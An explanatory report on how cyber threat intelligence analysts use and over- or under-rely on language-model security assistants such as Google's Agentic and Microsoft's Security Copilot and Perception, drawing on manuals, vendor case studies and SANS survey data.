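# How threat intelligence analysts use and rely on language-model assistants

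## What threat intelligence analysts do and what it means to rely on a machine

Cyber threat intelligence (CTI) is analysed information about attackers, their methods and their targets. Analysts produce it to inform decisions, such as which flaw to patch first, which partners to warn, or whether a government should publicly blame another for an attack. CTI analysts work for companies, governments and security vendors, usually close to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems, sorts alerts and responds to attacks. Many CTI and SOC analysts now use assistants, meaning language-model tools that answer questions, summarise or draft on request. How well this works depends partly on the tool and partly on what the analyst does with a wrong answer. The two jobs differ a good deal in how soon anyone would notice the error.

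### One incident, from question to feedback

Take an invented case. A clerk at a freight company opens a PDF that looks like a customs form. A script in the file downloads malware, the malware contacts a server under the attacker's control, and over the next two days somebody uses that foothold to reach a database and copy out several gigabytes of cargo records. An SOC analyst notices an alert about odd outbound traffic, isolates the clerk's machine and closes the hole. Then the head of security turns to the company's one CTI analyst and asks who this was, whether they picked the company on purpose, and whether they will be back. (The technical outline is close to a scenario that Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026), in *A SoK for SoCs*, use to explain how raw evidence becomes intelligence.)

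CTI teams describe their work as a cycle. *The CTI Process Hyperloop* (Jongman, 2023) lists the usual phases as planning and direction, collection, processing, analysis, production and dissemination, after which the finished product prompts new questions. SAMA's *Domain 1* (2022), which sets a baseline for organisations regulated by the Saudi central bank, gives nearly the same sequence. Teams are less orderly in practice. In the *SANS 2025 CTI Survey* (Brown and Sfakianakis, 2025), only 44% of 489 CTI professionals said their organisation had a formal, documented process for deciding which questions to work on.

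The cycle starts with a question, which often comes from outside the security department. Executives contributed to the list of questions at 52% of the organisations in that survey, up from 33% a year earlier. The analyst might already use an assistant at this stage, to break "will they be back?" into questions that evidence could settle, such as whether the same email reached other freight companies. The wording matters because a question like "Which Russian group did this?" presupposes that the attackers were Russian.

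**Collection** comes next. The freight company's analyst has the PDF, the malware, the email and the network logs, and runs the malware in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records everything a program does. Of the 18 practitioners whom Vasan and colleagues surveyed, 17 start from sandbox evidence, and 9 also collect logs from live networks. The 18 included SOC analysts, researchers and engineers at five organisations, all of whom regularly produce and share CTI. The analyst then turns to security vendors' reports, groups of companies that share warnings, news and criminal forums. An assistant could search, translate and summarise all of this. *Towards an AI-Enhanced Cyber Threat Intelligence Processing Pipeline* (Alevizos and Dekker, 2024) proposes that software should also judge credibility, giving a higher score to a threat that two independent sources report. The paper describes a design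 and does not study its use. Independence is also hard to judge, because two blog posts that paraphrase the same vendor's report should count as one source.

In the processing phase, the analyst has to separate the attacker's traces from everything else the machines were doing. A sandbox report lists thousands of file, registry and network events. The analyst must keep the address of the attacker's server and leave out the name of the clerk's computer, but the form of the two strings does not show which is which. Automatic extractors get this wrong. They may list the fingerprint of PowerShell, a standard Windows tool that attackers misuse, as a sign of attack. One practitioner described an automated feed that found a Google address in a threat report and then treated Google as malicious. The analyst also translates the attacker's behaviour into the codes of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue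 of attack techniques, so that other organisations can read it.

This work is tedious and an obvious place to use an assistant. Thirteen of the 18 practitioners named noisy logs as a difficulty, and ten named matching events to techniques. Vasan and colleagues tried three language models on these steps. The models separated malicious indicators from background noise better than fixed rules did, but they found only a fraction of the indicators in the evidence, so an analyst who reads only a model's list will miss the rest.

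In analysis, the analyst interprets the evidence. For the head of security's question, this means attribution, a judgement of which group, person or state carried out the attack, stated with a level of confidence. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* explains that an investigator may attribute an attack to a machine, to the person at the keyboard, or to the party ultimately responsible. Which of these matters depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. If the attacker was a hacker for hire, for example, good forensic work may identify how the intrusion was done but not who paid for it.

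*Expert Insights into Advanced Persistent Threats*, by Saha, Mattei and colleagues, gives the best description of how practitioners do this. It draws on interviews with 15 people, including malware analysts, incident responders and threat intelligence staff, about advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are skilled attackers who pick their targets. The interviewees first ask whether the attacker is an APT at all. One of them checks how many other customers of the same email gateway received the same message. If a thousand did, he concludes that the attacker wasn't targeting his company specifically. Suppose the freight company's analyst finds three recipients, all in shipping. She would then work out the attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures, the characteristic way the attacker operates, so that defenders know what else to look for in the network. One incident responder said that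 naming a country comes "right at the end, if at all".

For some victims, the attacker's country matters early. A threat intelligence researcher in the same study imagined defending a Ukrainian network with an intruder moving through it. He reasoned that Russian attackers would probably go straight for the central server and wipe everything, while Chinese attackers would try to stay, so he would want to stop the Russians first. Defenders who identified the wrong country would go to the wrong machines.

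The evidence for who carried out an attack is mostly circumstantial. In the freight case, the malware resembles a family that one vendor has tied to a state-backed group, the attacker's server sits with a hosting company that criminals also use, and the intruder kept office hours in a particular time zone. Each of these clues could also fit a different culprit. Saha and colleagues heard of one company that developed malware for some ten Chinese groups, of attackers who took over other attackers' servers, and of groups that sold their attacks on the dark web after using them, so that ordinary criminals could reuse them. Some attackers plant false clues. An assistant could propose candidates, set out the reasoning for each and point to weak evidence, a use that *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI agents in cybersecurity, presents as a hope. But a plausible wrong answer is hardest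 to tell from a right one at this point in the cycle.

The analyst then writes a report, the most common way of delivering intelligence (80% of the organisations that Brown and Sfakianakis surveyed use reports). One incident may need several: a page for the board, a technical file for the SOC, and a version for other freight companies with the clerk's name and the internal addresses removed. Of Vasan and colleagues' 18 practitioners, 17 worried about exposing private information when they share intelligence, more than named any other difficulty. An assistant can draft, shorten and redact reports, but it can also change a finding by leaving the words "low confidence" out of a summary.

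In principle, feedback closes the cycle. SOC staff run the new detection rules against their own data and report which ones fire on harmless activity. *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026) likewise describes feedback as checking against telemetry and reviewing false positives. Readers may also say whether the report was useful. Many teams give this stage little time, and Brown and Sfakianakis found that 84% of teams that measure their effectiveness do so by asking people in meetings. Neither kind of feedback tests whether the report names the right group, which it can get wrong even when the rules work well and the board is delighted with it.

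### How CTI work differs from SOC work

People blur the two jobs, and so do many studies of AI in security. The tasks overlap, and in smaller organisations one person may do both jobs. But the SOC analyst at the freight company had to decide whether an alert was a real attack and how to respond, with more alerts waiting. The CTI analyst has to explain a pattern across many events, most of which happened to other people. One malware analyst told Saha and colleagues that in a large organisation, the malware team takes the threat apart while threat intelligence is "connecting the dots".

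SOC and CTI analysts also have different amounts of time to work with. A SOC analyst has minutes or hours. A single well-supported attribution or intelligence report takes weeks of focused work, according to *Rising From the Ashes*, though a CTI analyst in the middle of an incident may have to offer a provisional view by the afternoon. The slower work leaves time to check, but that doesn't necessarily make it safer, because the analyst often has nothing to check against.

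If the SOC analyst decides that the odd traffic is harmless, she can check by calling the clerk, looking at the machine or running the file in a sandbox, and she will often know within hours. False alarms are quick to identify, but an attack that the SOC dismisses may stay hidden for a long time. One interviewee said that when his team catches an APT, it often finds that the reconnaissance began six or eight months earlier. Still, a missed attack usually leaves traces that somebody can find later, whereas analysts may never be able to settle whether an attribution is right, because no one confesses, the server is gone, and the only parties who know the answer have strong reasons to lie.

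Attribution figures from EuRepoC, the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, count accusations and can't show how many were right. EuRepoC's *Glossary* defines attribution as a process in which an actor "ascribes responsibility" for an incident to another. The figures therefore don't contradict the previous point, even though somebody eventually makes an attribution for the vast majority of incidents in the database and the average delay has been falling. An analyst who learns only that other people blamed the same group can't be sure that the group was responsible.

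Written procedures give analysts limited help. *Review of Human Decision-making during Incident Analysis* (Spring and Illari, 2018) covers the international standards for incident response, which apply more to security operations centers than to threat intelligence. It treats monitoring as almost wholly automated, and analysis and reporting as almost wholly human. It found that the standards had plenty of advice on how to carry out particular tasks, but little on what to do first when time is short or how to interpret the results. The review predates language-model assistants, and the standards may have improved since. If they haven't, assistants are offering interpretations where analysts have little written guidance for checking them.

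### What the machine does

A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a large amount of text and uses them to produce new text, a small piece at a time. It can summarise a report or explain a line of code without being given rules for doing so. On its own, it relies on what it learned in training, so it may have no information about a threat group that appeared last week.

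The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the system searches a collection of documents, such as a vendor's threat reports, and gives the model the most relevant passages along with the question. The answer can then be up to date and cite its sources. A cited passage may not support the claim, but the analyst can open it and check.

An agent is a language-model system that plans and carries out several steps, such as searches and queries, before it reports. If given the head of security's question, an agent could look up the server address, read six vendor reports, compare the malware and return a draft. The analyst then judges one finished product instead of a dozen small choices. She may not see some of those choices, such as which six reports to read, unless the system keeps a record and she reads it.

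The technical literature calls a fabricated answer a hallucination, meaning false or misleading output presented as fact. In CTI it might be a vendor report that doesn't exist, a technique code attached to the wrong behaviour, or a false claim that two names belong to one group. An invented alias is hard to tell from a real one because attacker naming is already confusing. Thirteen of the 15 practitioners in Saha and colleagues' study complained that different organisations use different names for the same attackers.

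### Accepting and rejecting

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of doing one's own checking. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the analyst acts on wrong advice. For example, the assistant names the wrong group, and she puts that name in the report. In an error of omission, she misses something because the machine did not flag it. For example, the assistant's summary of the network logs leaves out a second server, so she never looks for one, and the intruder still has a way in. Both patterns are older than language models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, trace them to research on aviation and on monitoring tasks with ordinary automated systems.

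Analysts can show anchoring and confirmation bias without using a machine. Anchoring occurs when a first value or suggestion influences later judgement, even after contrary evidence arrives. Confirmation bias is the habit of looking for, and giving more weight to, evidence that fits what one already believes. The two biases can work together. If the first thing the freight company's analyst reads is the name of a state-backed group, she may start from that name and then search for the group's known tools rather than for signs of a criminal gang. A colleague's remark could have the same effect, but an assistant can make such a suggestion at the start of every case.

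The goal is calibrated reliance, which means accepting the machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Distrusting the machine is not a remedy, because rejecting a correct answer is also a mistake. Since the output can be right or wrong and the analyst can accept or reject it, four outcomes are possible.

| | Analyst accepts | Analyst rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Good reliance: she saves time or learns something | Under-reliance: she loses a good lead or redoes the work |
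| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance: an error of commission | Good reliance: her check worked |

An invented example shows why the table matters. Ana and Ben each ask the same assistant 100 questions, and it gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Each of them accepts 80 answers. Ana accepts the 80 right ones, so she makes no mistakes. Ben accepts 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so he makes 32 mistakes, 16 by accepting wrong answers and 16 by rejecting right ones. Yet they use the assistant equally often, accept its answers at the same rate, and might both sincerely tell a survey that they "mostly" trust it.

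Carl accepts everything. He makes 20 mistakes, fewer than Ben, and looks sensible while the assistant is right 80% of the time. Then a new group appears that little has been published about, the assistant's accuracy drops to 50%, and Carl makes 50 mistakes without having changed his behaviour. So a single score for correct decisions is not enough either. One needs to measure separately the share of right answers a person accepts and the share of wrong answers they reject. Ben accepts 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, so he is equally likely to accept an answer whether it is right or wrong.

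Counting the accepted answers gives, at best, the totals of the table's two columns. Filling in the rows requires knowing which answers were right, and for an attribution, it's possible that nobody knows. Errors of omission also fit the table poorly, because an analyst can't reject a warning the assistant never gave.

Stated trust has some value as evidence. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. People were less likely to correct the system's errors if they had more favourable attitudes to AI or if correcting took extra effort. The participants were annotating data, not investigating intrusions, and their attitudes weren't randomly assigned, so the finding about attitudes is presumably a correlation. It suggests that enthusiasm predicts one kind of mistake, but a manager can't use it to tell whether a particular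 enthusiastic analyst is like Ana or like Carl.

Surveys can show how common a practice or an opinion is, provided that respondents know their own habits and report them honestly. They are also the only method here that reaches hundreds of teams. Query logs are better evidence of habits because they record what people asked and when, but they don't show whether an analyst checked the answer in another window or with a colleague. Researchers doing fieldwork can see some of that checking in person, but they can observe very few teams.

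Interviews can uncover people's reasons and cases that a questionnaire would miss, but they are a poor way to measure how common something is. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own study and warn that interviewees may present themselves in a good light. The timing also matters, because they interviewed between November 2023 and April 2024, when only two of the 15 interviewees mentioned using language models for this work.

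Only an experiment with planted errors fills in the whole table directly, because the researcher knows in advance which outputs are wrong and can compare people who saw them with people who did not. This usually means building a case or reusing an old one, and giving participants about an hour with it. They do not have three weeks to work on it, a sharing group to call, or a minister waiting for an attribution, as a working analyst might.

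## The assistants in use and what they show the analyst

Whether an analyst catches a wrong answer depends partly on what the product shows her besides the answer. If it names a group and links to the report that made the connection, she can open the report, but without the link she has to redo the search or trust the name. Microsoft's and Google's products are the easiest to compare because both companies publish manuals that describe their screens in some detail. Competitors include CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI and Recorded Future AI, both launched in 2023.

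### The products

Microsoft's main assistant is Security Copilot, a chat tool for security and IT staff that customers first tried in 2023. Microsoft (2026) announced in a post for the RSA security conference that analysts could now chat with it inside Defender, the portal where they handle alerts and incidents. Microsoft also confirmed in the post that two Microsoft 365 business licences, E5 and E7, include Copilot at no extra cost, so some teams will have the assistant without having chosen it.

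The Threat Intelligence Briefing Agent is the function aimed most directly at CTI analysts. It writes a regular report on current threats and the organisation's own weak points, which Microsoft (2025) estimates used to take hours or days. Microsoft's newest product, Perception, is a set of agents, mainly for SOCs, that investigate attacks and fix weaknesses. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft's Latest Security Play*, reported that a preview would open in August 2026, and Microsoft (2026) announced general availability in November. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*, that release covers only four defensive agents and one reconnaissance agent, and the integrations are still in preview.

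Google sells CTI teams a subscription database, Google Threat Intelligence, which combines reports from Mandiant, an incident-response firm, with files and scan results from VirusTotal. Google owns both. Agentic, the chat interface to the database, left preview in February 2026 (*February 2nd, 2026*, 2026). Google's *Release Notes* (2026) for the following months list a connection to dark web data and several additions to Agentic's malware analysis. Google also includes a Gemini assistant in Google SecOps, which SOC staff use to search their own logs.

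An analyst can also use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. The chatbot may search the web, but it can't see a paid intelligence database or a company's list of devices unless somebody connects it to them. The usual connector is a server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a language model query outside databases and tools. Microsoft has offered one in public preview for Sentinel, its system for storing and searching security logs. With a connector, the facts come from the database, but the chat program determines how much of the search the analyst sees, so two analysts who query the same database through different programs may differ greatly in how well they can check the answer. Connectors also carry a security risk. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announcement warns that agents call such servers and take actions, often with the user's own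 permissions.

### One request, two products

Suppose the freight company's analyst has a copy of the malware that the clerk's PDF downloaded. She wants to know who uses the malware and whether the company is exposed. She calculates the file's hash, a string that identifies the file, and pastes it into Google's Agentic with both questions.

The system first sends the question to a suitable agent. *The Agentic Shift* (Chua, 2026), a guide by a Google employee, describes one agent for broad questions about threats and another for files. The file agent looks up the hash. According to Google's *Agentic Platform* manual, it draws on Google's threat score, antivirus verdicts and associated files, and reports any threat actor, malware family or campaign already named in the file's record. If the file is new to Google, the analyst can upload it, and the system runs it in a private sandbox and reports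 what it did. For broader questions, according to Google's *Agentic User Guide*, the agents prioritize intelligence that Google has curated, add public material that Google has filtered, and sometimes search the web.

While the agent works, the analyst can open a panel to see its plan and a box for each search with the raw data returned. The answer follows, then links to sources and a few suggested follow-up questions.

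In a worked example in Chua's guide, a user with an alert about a suspicious file asks only whether the file is malicious. Agentic replies that it is, with high severity, and adds that the file is associated with TEMP.Hex, a Chinese espionage group also known as Mustang Panda. The next part of the guide begins: "Now that we know the malware's attribution, we can take it a step further." The user then has the agent take the file apart and write a YARA rule, a pattern for finding similar files.

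The guide moves too quickly from "associated with" to "attribution". A record that links a file to Mustang Panda is evidence about who has used the file before, but it doesn't establish who sent it to this company, because several groups may use the same malware. With only a hash, the agent can't weigh the rest of the freight company's evidence, such as the email, the attacker's server or the intruder's office hours. The association may well be correct. Who sent the file hardly matters to the person in Chua's example, who needs to know whether to worry about a running program, but it is the main question for the CTI analyst, who receives a name before she has started to investigate.

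Agentic is less useful for finding out whether the company is exposed. It can check whether an actor has set off notifications in the company's feed of indicators, but the manual doesn't describe it searching the company's computers. Chua's solution is to take the new hash or rule to another system, such as Google SecOps, and search the company's network there.

Microsoft's briefing agent starts with the customer's own vulnerabilities and looks for attackers who are exploiting them. According to Microsoft, the customer chooses how many vulnerabilities the agent researches, how many days back it looks, and which region and industry matter. The agent runs every seven days by default. It chooses each step based on the result of the last one, then produces a summary and a technical analysis, including any vulnerability under active attack and what this could mean for the organisation. It emails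 the briefing to a person or a distribution list.

These settings determine what the agent can miss. If the freight company selects "transport" and its own region, the agent could miss a gang that has so far attacked only insurers. More seriously for this case, the intruder got in because a clerk opened a file, and a briefing that starts from unpatched software might include little about that, however good the research.

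The exposure figures can also mislead. To count vulnerable machines, the agent needs permission to read each group of devices. Microsoft warns in its manual that without this access the exposure section may show "not available" or return zero results. An analyst who sees "not available" has reason to find out why, but she can't tell from a zero whether the company has no exposed machines or the agent couldn't look at any. If an administrator grants access to nine device groups and forgets the tenth, the count will presumably be too low, which is even harder to notice. The analyst can therefore make an error of omission even when the language model has made no mistake.

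### What the analyst can check

The table covers the features most likely to affect reliance. It is based on the makers' manuals and product pages, which may not describe every feature.

| | Google's Agentic | Microsoft's briefing agent | Microsoft Perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Links to sources** | Yes, split into Google's database and the web | None described | Evidence to review with triage verdicts |
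| **Visible steps** | Plan, searches and the raw data they returned | Map of the steps behind each briefing | Reasoning for verdicts and a log of every action |
| **Confidence level for an attribution** | None described | None described | None described |
| **Named threat actors** | Yes, sometimes without being asked | Covers recent activity by threat actors | Not described |
| **Approval by a person** | None described | None described before the email goes out | Before critical actions |
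| **Warning about errors** | Answers may be inaccurate, so double-check critical information | None in the setup guides | None, though it advises starting with low-risk tasks |

Google promises that a source backs every piece of information in an Agentic answer. If that holds, it is the most useful feature in the table. According to the manual, though, the links come at the end of the response, so the analyst may have to work out which source supports which claim. The split between Google's database and the web helps her judge how much vetting a source has had, but not whether the sources are independent of each other.

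Google Cloud promises less for the Gemini assistant in Google SecOps, describing links to "some of the articles" behind a summary. Google Cloud's *Answer Threat Intelligence questions with Gemini* cautions that answers may vary because most editions lack full access to Mandiant and VirusTotal. One of its sample questions is "What is UNC3782?" UNC is Mandiant's prefix for a cluster of activity that it hasn't yet tied to a known group. Two analysts whose companies pay for different editions could therefore ask about the same cluster and reach different conclusions, and the one with less data might never learn what her answer left out.

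The visible steps are either raw search results or "thinking" text, and the search results are much better evidence. They record what the software searched for and what it got back, so the analyst can check whether a claim in the answer came from them. The "thinking" text is more output from the same language model, and it can sound sensible whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. Google presents both as a way to detect hallucinations, but an analyst short on time would do better to check the search results.

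Even the search results cover only what the agent looked for. If it never searched for criminal gangs that use the same malware, no box will show the omission. The analyst has to notice the gap herself, which is easier if she listed possible culprits before asking the agent.

Microsoft's activity map takes more effort to reach. An analyst who reads the briefing in Defender has to go to the agent's settings, open its activity page in the separate Copilot portal, and select the report and then the map. This is a minor nuisance for her, but people on the email list may never see the map. Microsoft's *Threat Intelligence Briefing Agent (standalone experience)* manual describes a shorter route for people already working in the Copilot portal. Both versions have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and in Defender a user can direct the feedback to the agent to teach it "what you like". But a reader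 can like a wrong briefing, particularly if it confirms what she already believed.

The lack of a confidence level matters most for attribution. In Chua's example, "high severity" describes how dangerous the file is, but a hurried reader could easily take it as a measure of how sure the system is about Mustang Panda, which is named in the same sentence. "Associated with" doesn't indicate how confident the system is, so the analyst has to judge that herself. She can ask the assistant for a confidence level, but the answer would also be text from the model, and neither maker explains how to interpret it.

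The prompts that Google suggests could do more here. In one sample from the user guide, the analyst asks Agentic to analyse an attack and identify "the associated threat actor", without adding "if known" or asking for alternatives. Chua's guide has a much more careful template for a full malware report. The agent must put an evidence tag on every finding and go back to the code if it can't explain how a capability works. But that second check applies only to what the malware can do. For attribution, the template includes "who" in the opening summary and a line for "any associations or attributions" near the end, and neither requires rival candidates or a confidence level. A team could fix this by adding two sentences to its own saved prompts.

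Google acknowledges that Agentic makes mistakes. In its user guide, it calls the malware agent "junior" and tells users to ask for the reasoning behind output that "seems off" rather than ignore it. This is sensible advice for errors that users can notice. A report blaming the theft of cargo records on a group known only for attacking banks would seem off, but one blaming a well-known espionage group probably wouldn't, even if a criminal gang was responsible.

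Two other tips in the guide conflict. Users should open a new conversation when they change topic, so that old context doesn't influence new answers. But if the first response isn't perfect, they should refine it with follow-up questions instead of starting again. Follow-up questions work for a badly formatted table, but if the first response named the wrong group, that name stays in the context for every later answer. Sharing a conversation in Agentic creates the same problem, because the recipient gets a copy to continue and so starts with the first analyst's questions and suspect. The second analyst would do better to start a new conversation from the evidence alone.

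Agentic also deletes conversations after 30 days without activity, but attributions can come up for review many months later. An analyst who wants to keep the searches behind a published judgement should save them when she publishes.

### From answers to investigations

On the Perception page, Microsoft calls Security Copilot "AI that assists" and Perception "AI that acts", and it prices them separately. The distinction is less clear in practice, because Copilot also has agents, including one that searches up to about 100 megabytes of security data in a multi-step investigation, and the chat in Defender can gather more evidence while it answers. Google's Agentic also chooses its own tools. In 2023 analysts mostly asked for a summary or a translated query and then decided what to do next, whereas by late 2026 they can hand over the whole sequence of steps.

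In Perception, customers can set the triage and investigation agents to run on a trigger, before any analyst opens the alert. The Triage Agent reaches a verdict and explains it. The Attack Investigation Agent then takes the incidents that remain, follows the evidence across laptops, accounts and email, reconstructs the timeline and recommends a response, such as isolating a device. Microsoft states that the Triage Agent can handle about 80% of alerts in a typical Defender queue, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the verdicts are right. An attack that triage wrongly dismisses may never reach the investigation agent.

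In *THE PROMPT for Microsoft Security*, a newsletter for people who use these products, Trent (2026) expects analysts to spend less time clicking through the same steps and more time setting limits and judging the agents' reasoning. In *Automated Malware Triage and Analysis with Google Agentic Threat Intelligence*, Rozmann and Kapellmann Zafra (2026), who work on threat intelligence at Google, similarly want investigators to leave the tedious analysis and concentrate on decisions. Much of the work is tedious and analysts will be glad to lose it, but doing it is also how they come to know the evidence. An analyst who has read the logs may remember a connection that didn't fit, which someone who has read only the timeline would not know about.

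Chris Betz, the head of security at Google Cloud, goes further in an interview with Zorz (2026), *Google Cloud CISO talks agentic AI security*, and predicts that an alert will become "the final, verified conclusion of an automated investigation". Junior analysts would then verify automated actions, and he says the systems should let a person understand any defensive decision in 60 seconds and reverse it in 30. This is a reasonable target for the SOC, because if an agent wrongly cuts a laptop off the network, somebody can read why and reconnect it. It works badly for CTI, because a person can understand the sentence "Mustang Panda did this" in two seconds, but checking it may take weeks. A company that has already told its board or the press can't retract the claim in 30 seconds.

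The approval steps have the same limit. Microsoft promises that Perception will ask for approval before critical actions, such as containing an account. This is a human-in-the-loop arrangement, in which a person must approve output before it is used. Naming a group in an incident summary isn't an action in this sense, so Microsoft describes no step that would hold the name for review, although it may influence the customer's decisions for months. For CTI, the only human review comes from whoever reads the draft.

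Even in the SOC, Microsoft doesn't require human approval for every action. Vulnerability shielding, a Defender feature in preview, temporarily protects unpatched systems. It is on by default, and during an active attack it applies its controls autonomously. Some attacks move so fast that Microsoft may be right that waiting for a person would do more harm. But a customer can't assume that "human in control" describes every product in the range, and has to check the settings of each one.

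### What the customer stories leave out

Vendors promote these products with customer stories. The best known is about St. Luke's University Health Network, a hospital group. According to Microsoft's RSA post, a Defender agent that sorts reports of phishing emails saves the network's analysts more than 200 hours a month, which would be somewhat more than one full-time job. But this is SOC work, and phishing triage is unusually repetitive, so we could learn little about CTI even from an accurate figure.

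The post doesn't explain how anyone arrived at the 200 hours. Perhaps somebody timed analysts before and after, or perhaps somebody multiplied the number of alerts by a guess at the minutes each one used to take. It omits the number of alerts and analysts, and whether the total allows for time spent checking the agent's verdicts. Above all, it doesn't mention mistakes. A team could save 200 hours by accepting every verdict unread, and the story would look the same. (Microsoft also cites randomised trials of this agent, which are better evidence than a customer's total.)

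In another story from the post, an unnamed telecommunications company used an agent to sort over 40,000 alerts about possible data leaks in 90 days, and the agent picked out the 10% that most needed investigation. If one in a thousand of the remaining 36,000 or so was a real leak, the company missed about 36. The true number could be zero, but someone would have to check a sample of the discarded alerts to find out, and Microsoft doesn't report that anyone did. The technology chief of a renewable energy company, also unnamed, says a two-week process for dealing with vulnerabilities now takes two minutes, which is about ten thousand times faster. Presumably the two weeks included a lot of waiting for other people, and the two minutes are only the agent's running time, without the work of testing and installing the fixes.

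For Perception, Microsoft quotes an IT security architect at TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, who calls the Triage Agent's work a "helpful foundation" for faster and more effective decisions. The claim is modest, and it can't be checked because he gives no figures.

In 2023, Microsoft surveyed its preview customers and reported that they had saved "up to 40 percent" of their analysts' time on basic tasks, including investigation, threat hunting and threat intelligence assessments. That is the top of the range, so the typical customer may have saved far less. Microsoft gave neither the number of respondents nor a separate figure for threat intelligence. Its article featured Avanade, a consultancy that Microsoft co-founded with Accenture. By 2026, Avanade was also selling its own Security Copilot agent.

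## Surveys of adoption, use and trust

The annual CTI survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company, is probably the best measure of how many CTI teams use AI. In SANS Institute's *SANS 2024 CTI Survey* (2024), nearly a quarter of respondents used AI and another 38% planned to. A year later, Brown and Sfakianakis, who write the survey reports, put the figure at more than a third of organisations. For the latest edition, SANS collected 401 responses between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 45% of organisations were using AI in their CTI work, according to SANS Institute's *91% of CISOs Value Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026), and another 32% planned to.

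The growth is probably real, though its size is uncertain. If the 401 respondents were a random sample, the true figure would probably be within about five points of 45%, but respondents choose to take part, and the mix of people can change from year to year. Of the 489 who answered in 2025, only 101 gave their job as CTI analyst, while 93 were threat researchers and 75 worked in security operations. Across all roles, 191 worked for companies that sell security services, which may well adopt new tools sooner than other companies.

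Respondents' plans to use AI are a poor forecast of actual use. In 2024, over 60% of respondents either used AI or planned to, but two years later only 45% were using it. Different people answered each year, so this isn't a strict test. Still, Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, noticed the same pattern with moving SOCs to the cloud. For three years running, more respondents planned to move than did.

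### What CTI teams use AI for

Flare, one of the 2026 survey's sponsors, breaks down the uses in *6 Key Findings from the SANS CTI Survey* (2026). The most common is summarising data and writing reports (56%), followed by parsing, normalising and extracting information (46%), automating workflows (45%) and using AI built into vendors' products (42%).

Flare doesn't explain what these are percentages of. The 56% can't be the share of all organisations that use AI to summarise or write reports today, because only 45% use AI at all. If Flare means 56% of current users, about a quarter of all organisations use AI for this. If Flare also counts organisations that plan to use AI, the figure is up to 43%, but some of those organisations haven't started using it.

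Analysts most often use language-model assistants for tasks that come before and after attribution. These uses can still cause harm, since a summary can omit a caveat and an extraction can miss indicators.

The 2025 survey is the only one of these with ratings of AI for each phase of the intelligence cycle. Respondents rated AI's value in each phase as low, medium or high, or answered that they were unsure.

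| Phase | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 12.1% | 18.7% | 23.6% |
| Processing and enrichment | 12.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| Analysis | 12.4% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Dissemination | 17.9% | 18.1% | 11.3% |
| Detection and feedback | 19.0% | 21.2% | 7.4% |

Analysis scored highest, but the survey defined it as helping analysts to prioritise and process information "through scoring and summarization". A respondent who chose "high" was therefore favourably rating a tool that ranks and shortens reports, and may never have used it to attribute an attack. The wording also explains why dissemination scored badly in 2025 although report writing was part of the top use a year later. The 2025 question described dissemination as tailoring detection to each customer, which is very different from writing a report for the board. The definition of collection was even more unusual, since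 it referred to gathering intelligence to train AI models.

Brown and Sfakianakis also asked about phases where teams were "either using or planning to use" AI, so some of the ratings are guesses by people who had not yet tried it.

The 2026 results provide little evidence about how analysts check assistants' output. SANS reported that the human-in-the-loop model was "holding firm", and SOCRadar's *2026 SANS CTI Survey Report* (2026), from another sponsor, adds that respondents stressed in write-in answers that analysts must oversee high-stakes decisions. These findings are good evidence of what those respondents believe but weak evidence of what they do in daily work, especially as most formal CTI teams have fewer than four full-time staff and 38% of respondents named burnout as a limit on their analysts. Flare reports that nearly a quarter of organisations rely on one person or share the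 job among people with other duties. In such teams, the person who reviews an assistant's answer may be the same person who asked the question and needs the answer.

SANS has announced that Brown and Sfakianakis will present *2027 SANS Cyber Threat Intelligence Survey Insights*, which will cover how CTI teams are adapting their methods to AI. For now, figures on mistakes come only from surveys of security staff in general.

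### Security staff in general

The most useful of these surveys, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), had 536 responses from security and IT staff. Security managers and directors made up 14% of respondents and SOC analysts 10%. CTI analysts weren't among the four largest groups, so the results provide little direct evidence about them.

Bromiley found that 78% of respondents' organisations actively used AI in their cybersecurity strategy, up from 50% in 2025. Much of this use was limited, with 21% of these organisations still experimenting and 33% having deployed AI without making it essential. Another 27% had worked it into daily operations, 11% called it critical to their mission, and 7% let it run with very little oversight.

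The most common tools were Microsoft Copilot (53%), ChatGPT (42%) and Google's security products (37%). "Microsoft Copilot" could mean Security Copilot or the general office assistant. Respondents used generative AI mainly to analyse logs (56%), explain threats (51%) and write code (50%), and 40% used it to write incident reports. Explaining threats is the closest of these to CTI work, though it could cover anything from describing a malware family to suggesting who is behind an attack.

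Bromiley also asked how many times in the past year an AI security tool's guidance had led the team in the wrong direction. About a third (32%) answered "never", 23% said one to five times, 20% six to ten, 13% eleven to twenty and 9% more than twenty. So about two-thirds of respondents knew of at least one such case, and 42% knew of six or more.

This question comes closer than any other in the surveys to counting errors of commission, because a team that goes in the wrong direction has acted on the advice, at least for a while. It is still a poor measure of the tools' reliability because it ignores how often teams use them. Being misled twenty times a year would be alarming for a team that consults its assistant once a day, but rather good for one whose software sorts thousands of alerts a week. The answers also depend on memory, since presumably few teams keep a tally.

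A team can report only the errors it has discovered, so a CTI analyst who has unknowingly blamed the wrong group would truthfully answer "never" if asked about such errors. Omissions are even harder to notice, and only 25% of respondents tracked what share of real threats their AI caught.

On trust, Bromiley asked where respondents were confident in AI's security decisions "without human interaction". They could tick as many areas as they liked:

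| Area | Share confident without human interaction |
|---|---|
| Classifying threats | 49% |
| Prioritising vulnerabilities | 40% |
| Responding to incidents | 37% |
| Sorting and ranking alerts | 37% |
| Confirming that a threat is real | 30% |
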